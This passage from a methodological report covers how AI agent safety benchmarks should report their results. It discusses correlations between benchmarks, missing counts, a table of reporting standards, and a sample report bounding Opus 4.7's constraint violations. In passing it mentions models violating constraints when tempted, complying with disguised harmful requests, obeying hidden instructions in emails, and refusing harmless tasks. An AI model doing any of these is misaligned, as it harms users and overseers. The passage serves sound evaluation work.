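The number of models also limits what such studies can show, and running each model on more cases does not remove that limit. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and recognition of harmless runs on R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from these 18 models, a quarter have a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

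Tests of similar behaviour can agree. AgentHarm had a correlation of +0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by standard tricks, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The interval was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97. Disagreement between benchmarks is therefore no reason to dismiss them all. A developer worried about hidden instructions in emails should use a test of hidden instructions rather than an average over several benchmarks, which would hide that weakness.

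### What a benchmark should report

Many publications leave out basic numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public reports on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and cases tested. None of the reports described how strongly repeated or related cases were correlated. Of the 45 benchmarks and related tools that Li and colleagues catalogued, 26 omit the number of tasks or tools. Of the 40 that test agents' behaviour, 24 report safety but not whether the agent completed its task.

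Both works propose reporting standards. Kaur's standard focuses on counts, bounds and the claim they support. The taxonomy's standard adds the agent's permissions, the realism of the environment, the severity of violations, how often the agent refuses harmless tasks, and checks on the judges. The table combines the items from both standards that would have made the results above easier to interpret.

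| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Violations and valid runs as exact counts, for each scenario | They can compute a bound by scenario and an exact test between two agents. |
| Runs lost to errors or invalid output | Llama 4 Maverick lost six runs on ODCV-Bench. If all six had been violations, its rate would be 22.5% and GPT-5.5 would look safer. |
| Results for each training run | An average can combine very safe agents with very unsafe ones. |
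| The scoring rule, its cut-off and the judges' errors against human labels | A different cut-off can reverse a ranking, and judges can share a blind spot. |
| Task completion and refusals of harmless tasks | An agent that does nothing has a clean record. |
| Exact model version, settings and permissions | The next version may behave quite differently. |
| How many tests, versions and comparisons the evaluator made | The cleanest of ten results is weaker evidence than a single planned one. |
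| The smallest difference that the test was designed to detect | They can tell "no difference" from "too few episodes". |

Kaur also asks evaluators to report two bounds, one from the raw counts and one from a model of the correlation such as the beta-binomial. It is simpler to count scenarios instead of runs, as in the 8.8% limit for Opus 4.7, and this works when each scenario is an independent draw.

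A report on Opus 4.7 that follows these rules could be short. A panel of three other language models detected no violations in 80 runs, which covered two wordings of each of 40 scenarios designed to tempt the model. With 95% confidence, at most 7.2% of further scenarios of this kind would lead to a violation in either wording. Opus 4.7 violated its constraints less often than Llama 4 Maverick on the same scenarios, but the test was too small to compare it with Opus 4.5. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would require 2,995 scenarios without a violation, rather than 40.
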